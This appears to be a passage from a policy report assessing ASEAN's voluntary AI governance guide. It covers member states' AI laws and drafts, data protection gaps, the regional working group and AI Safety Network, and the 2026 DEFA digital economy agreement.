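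Brunei is also the clearest case of a government using the guide. Its technology industry authority issued a voluntary national guide in 2025 and cited ASEAN's as a key piece of guidance. In 2024 the US-ASEAN Business Council wrote that the ASEAN guide's effectiveness would depend on how closely member states referred to it, and by that test Brunei is a success. But the citation doesn't prove that ASEAN's text changed what Brunei's officials wrote, since they could have found most of the same principles elsewhere.

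The members now range from a country with a binding AI law to one whose digital plan doesn't mention AI.

| Country | Position | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Binding AI law in force | March 2026 |
| Malaysia | Voluntary framework, with a bill due in Parliament in early 2027 | October 2026 |
| Indonesia | Two presidential regulations awaiting signature | September 2026 |
| Thailand | Draft law under revision, with no date for passing it | February 2026 |
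| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and a testing toolkit | February 2026 |
| Philippines | AI strategy that predates the guide | February 2026 |
| Brunei | Voluntary guide that cites ASEAN's | End of 2025 |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | AI strategies still in preparation | February 2026 |
| Timor-Leste | Digital plan that does not mention AI | February 2026 |

### Why the guide depends on data protection laws

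Fong worries more about missing data protection laws than about missing AI strategies. At the time of her survey, Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no such law in operation. Laos has one that covers digital data, the kind that matters for AI. Brunei published its data protection order in 2025, the same year as its AI guide.

A voluntary guide depends on these laws because it creates no legal duties. ASEAN asks organisations to handle personal data lawfully, but this requires little where the law hardly mentions personal data. Suppose a bank in Phnom Penh uses customers' phone records to score their loan applications. If it follows the guide, it will tell applicants about the system and correct any mistakes they report. If it doesn't, they have no general data protection law to invoke. A customer in Singapore could complain to the PDPC about the misuse of personal data, whether or not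 the bank followed the guide.

Data protection laws also tend to create an authority whose staff can learn to supervise AI. PDPC helped produce Singapore's AI framework and AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. In Europe, the board of national data protection authorities has encouraged governments to give these authorities a role in enforcing the EU AI Act. Fong thinks Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are best placed to do something similar. Their officials would still need new skills, because supervising an AI system involves more than checking how a company collects data.

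Timor-Leste has more basic problems. The UN's trade and development body estimated that 34% of its people used the internet in 2023, compared with 58.5% in Myanmar, the next lowest in ASEAN. Fong expects the country will need broader digital development before it makes plans specific to AI.

### Similar principles from other sources

Many national policies in the region resemble the guide, but this is weak evidence that governments copied it. According to Fong, most frameworks in Southeast Asia draw on the OECD's AI principles, the EU's ethics guidelines, UNESCO's recommendation, international technical standards and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ASEAN's drafters also consulted some of these texts. Two governments can therefore adopt nearly the same principles without either having used the guide.

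The dates also limit how much national policy can be attributed to the guide. Singapore published its framework four years before the guide and influenced it. Thailand started drafting its law in 2023, with the EU AI Act as its template. Fong lists the EU, South Korea and Japan as the foreign models that Vietnam consulted for its law. More specific borrowing, such as the use of ASEAN's form or its three levels of human involvement, would be better evidence of influence than another commitment to fairness and transparency.

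### Vietnam's binding law

Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The law took effect on 1 March 2026, and the government is phasing it in over four years. It classifies systems as high, medium or low risk. Riskier systems face stricter requirements, such as documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight.

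Vietnam adapted the approach from the EU. The EU counts prohibited systems as its highest risk class, but Vietnam classifies only lawful systems, so it has fewer classes. Fong adds that the EU looks mainly at what a system is used for, while Vietnam looks at its impact. In July 2026, however, the Vietnamese government published a list of 46 high-risk systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). Companies in Vietnam can now look up some of what ASEAN's guide leaves them to estimate.

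Kashyap (2026) recounts in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that two days before Vietnam's law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for an 18-month moratorium. The law started on schedule, but it gives systems already in use 12 months to comply. Existing systems in healthcare, education and finance have 18 months, until September 2027, which is as long as the industry requested. Hospitals and banks may well need longer to check their systems, but their patients and customers are also among the people whom a bad decision would hurt most. None of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to judge how strictly Vietnam will enforce them.

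Kashyap accepts that delays can be reasonable if institutions use the time well. Suppliers should share their test results and known limitations, and banks, hospitals and ministries should run their own tests on local data, because a model that works well in English may fail on Thai medical notes. Someone must also be accountable when a system goes wrong. Vietnam requires foreign suppliers of high-risk systems to keep a local contact point, and those whose systems need certification must also have a business presence or a representative in the country. If a foreign supplier ignores the rules, the regulator can still hold the Vietnamese bank or hospital responsible for checking what it bought.

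### Drafts in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia

Thailand's draft made little progress for two years. The agency in charge later said it had needed to adapt the European template to local circumstances. The agency held a public consultation in 2025 and was still revising the draft principles when Fong wrote. The draft leaves each sector's regulator to decide which uses of AI are high risk, on the grounds that these regulators know their fields better and that a wrong classification would burden businesses for no benefit. This makes sense for banking or healthcare but works less well for recruitment, which happens in every industry and could easily end up with no regulator responsible for it.

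Indonesia also prefers to work by sector and has identified several, including finance, education and healthcare. Fong describes its planned framework as soft law, although it will take the form of presidential regulations. She expected the president to sign them in early 2026, but two regulations, on an AI roadmap and on AI ethics, were still awaiting signature in September. Indonesia's banking regulator has issued its own guidance on AI governance.

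In October 2026, Malaysia's digital minister told Parliament that the government would present an AI governance bill early in 2027. The minister described it as a framework for all sectors that would complement each sector's existing laws. Malaysia's current framework is voluntary, so the bill could change a lot, depending on what duties it contains.

### What ASEAN has built on the guide

ASEAN set up the working group in March 2024, a month after the guide recommended it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which led the guide's development, also chairs the group. In January 2025 the digital ministers gave the group the job of coordinating all of ASEAN's work on AI, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. By September 2025 it had met five times.

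Its main product is the generative AI guide of January 2025, which supplements the first guide. It covers the six risks of generative AI that ASEAN named in the first guide, as well as the wider dangers of highly advanced models. Unlike the first guide, it focuses on policy recommendations for ASEAN to consider. ASEAN also approved a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which is meant to give governments practical tools.

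The group has worked quickly, but mostly on documents, meetings and training. IMDA lists monitoring new technology among the group's tasks, but not monitoring members' progress, which Ngo had asked for. The group has run a seminar with Microsoft and a course for policy leaders with Google. IMDA's examples of the group's partners in academia and civil society are the ASEAN Foundation, which ASEAN created, and UNESCO, a UN agency. It would be useful to add independent organisations that represent workers or consumers, since companies already have a good deal of access.

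ASEAN's leaders agreed to create another body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, in a declaration dated 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). According to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a press release from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, the network is to support the working group through research, training and cooperation, and to include both guides in its own guidance. None of the tasks described in the press release involves inspecting companies. Malaysia will host the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, The Star reported in January (*Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026).

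The network is behind schedule. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, looked forward to its formal establishment "by early 2026". In July 2026, he changed this to "within this year" in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*. The members with the least expertise, whom the network was supposed to help, lose most from the delay, though a delay of some months is no disaster.

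### DEFA and AI

ASEAN's economic ministers signed DEFA in Manila on 14 November 2026, the day before the leaders' summit opened there. At the opening ceremony, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines handed the signed agreement to Kao (Nuval, 2026, *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*). DEFA will enter into force in mid-May 2027, 180 days after the signing, and replace a 2019 e-commerce agreement.

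DEFA binds governments, but it is unclear how much it will require of them on AI. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) includes AI among the subjects of DEFA's "common rules". Kao spoke instead of cooperation in emerging technologies, particularly AI, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* also describes this part as cooperation. If Kao and the foundation are right, DEFA will commit governments to work together on AI without giving companies new duties or rejected loan applicants new rights.

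Another part of DEFA could affect AI oversight indirectly. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026) reports that Singapore's trade ministry said the agreement covers the protection of source code. In other trade agreements, such clauses usually stop governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of doing business, often with exceptions for regulators. If any exception in DEFA is narrow, a country could find it harder to examine high-risk AI systems later.

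DEFA also lets willing countries start a project and others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would allow ASEAN to move faster than its slowest member. The first projects are likely to concern digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents, so AI projects may come later.

### Have companies changed their practice?

It is still unclear whether the guide has changed how companies behave. Fong's survey covers governments, and the UCARE.AI case predates the guide, so neither answers the question. Companies don't have to report that they follow the guide or show anyone their completed form, so there would be little public evidence of any changes they made.

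Good evidence would come from comparing what companies did before and after 2024, for example whether they tested for bias or let people appeal against automated decisions. The comparison would also have to separate the guide's effect from other influences. A bank in Singapore might improve its testing because of its regulator, and an exporter might do so because of the EU AI Act.

Singapore's experience with banks suggests that guidance works better when a supervisor checks whether it is followed. In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the banks' regulator, examined how a sample of banks handled AI and then issued guidance for the whole industry. It can't fine a bank for ignoring the guidance, but Kashyap explains that it can check during inspections whether the bank follows it and look more closely at one that doesn't. ASEAN's guide has no such supervisor unless a national regulator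 decides to use it in the same way.

ASEAN's current plans for small companies focus more on using AI than on governing it. Kao said in July that ASEAN was preparing a leaders' declaration on AI and the growth of small firms for the November summit. Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, intends to continue this work, including through shared AI tools, according to Baharudin (2026) in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. Shared tools could reduce the costs that worried Fong in 2024 if they have testing and documentation built in. Otherwise, more small firms will use AI without being better able to check it.

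### More time, or rules that drift apart?

Voluntary principles may give governments time to hire the staff and write the laws they need. Brunei's experience supports this view, since it went from having no AI strategy to having a guide and a data protection order within two years. Thailand also had good reason not to rush through a European-style law that didn't suit it. But Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar still have no finished strategy after the same two years. The guide sets no deadline, whereas Vietnam's law at least gives companies and regulators a date to work towards.

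If member states wait, their rules can diverge. ERIA attributes regional fragmentation to only six members having explicit AI strategies. Fong is less concerned and finds the principles fairly consistent across the region. Both can be right, because governments can agree that AI should be fair but disagree about which systems need checking. For example, a company selling loan-scoring software would consult the national list of high-risk systems in Vietnam, would need the financial regulator's view under Thailand's draft, and could follow a voluntary guide in Brunei. It might have to prepare separate evidence for each country for the same software.

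The guide didn't cause these differences, some of which began before it. Pressure from larger powers could widen them. In May 2025, for example, Malaysia announced that its national AI system used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That October, it signed a trade agreement with the United States that discourages preferential economic cooperation with countries that endanger essential American interests. Malaysia could face 24% tariffs if it doesn't comply. Other governments will have different suppliers and trade interests to protect.

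Weaker members could have more time, with less divergence between national rules, if ASEAN agreed on a few practical matters, such as a common definition of high risk or a standard set of test records that every regulator would accept. DEFA's flexible approach might suit this. For example, Vietnam and Singapore could start by recognising each other's tests, and Cambodia could join once it had a regulator able to interpret them.
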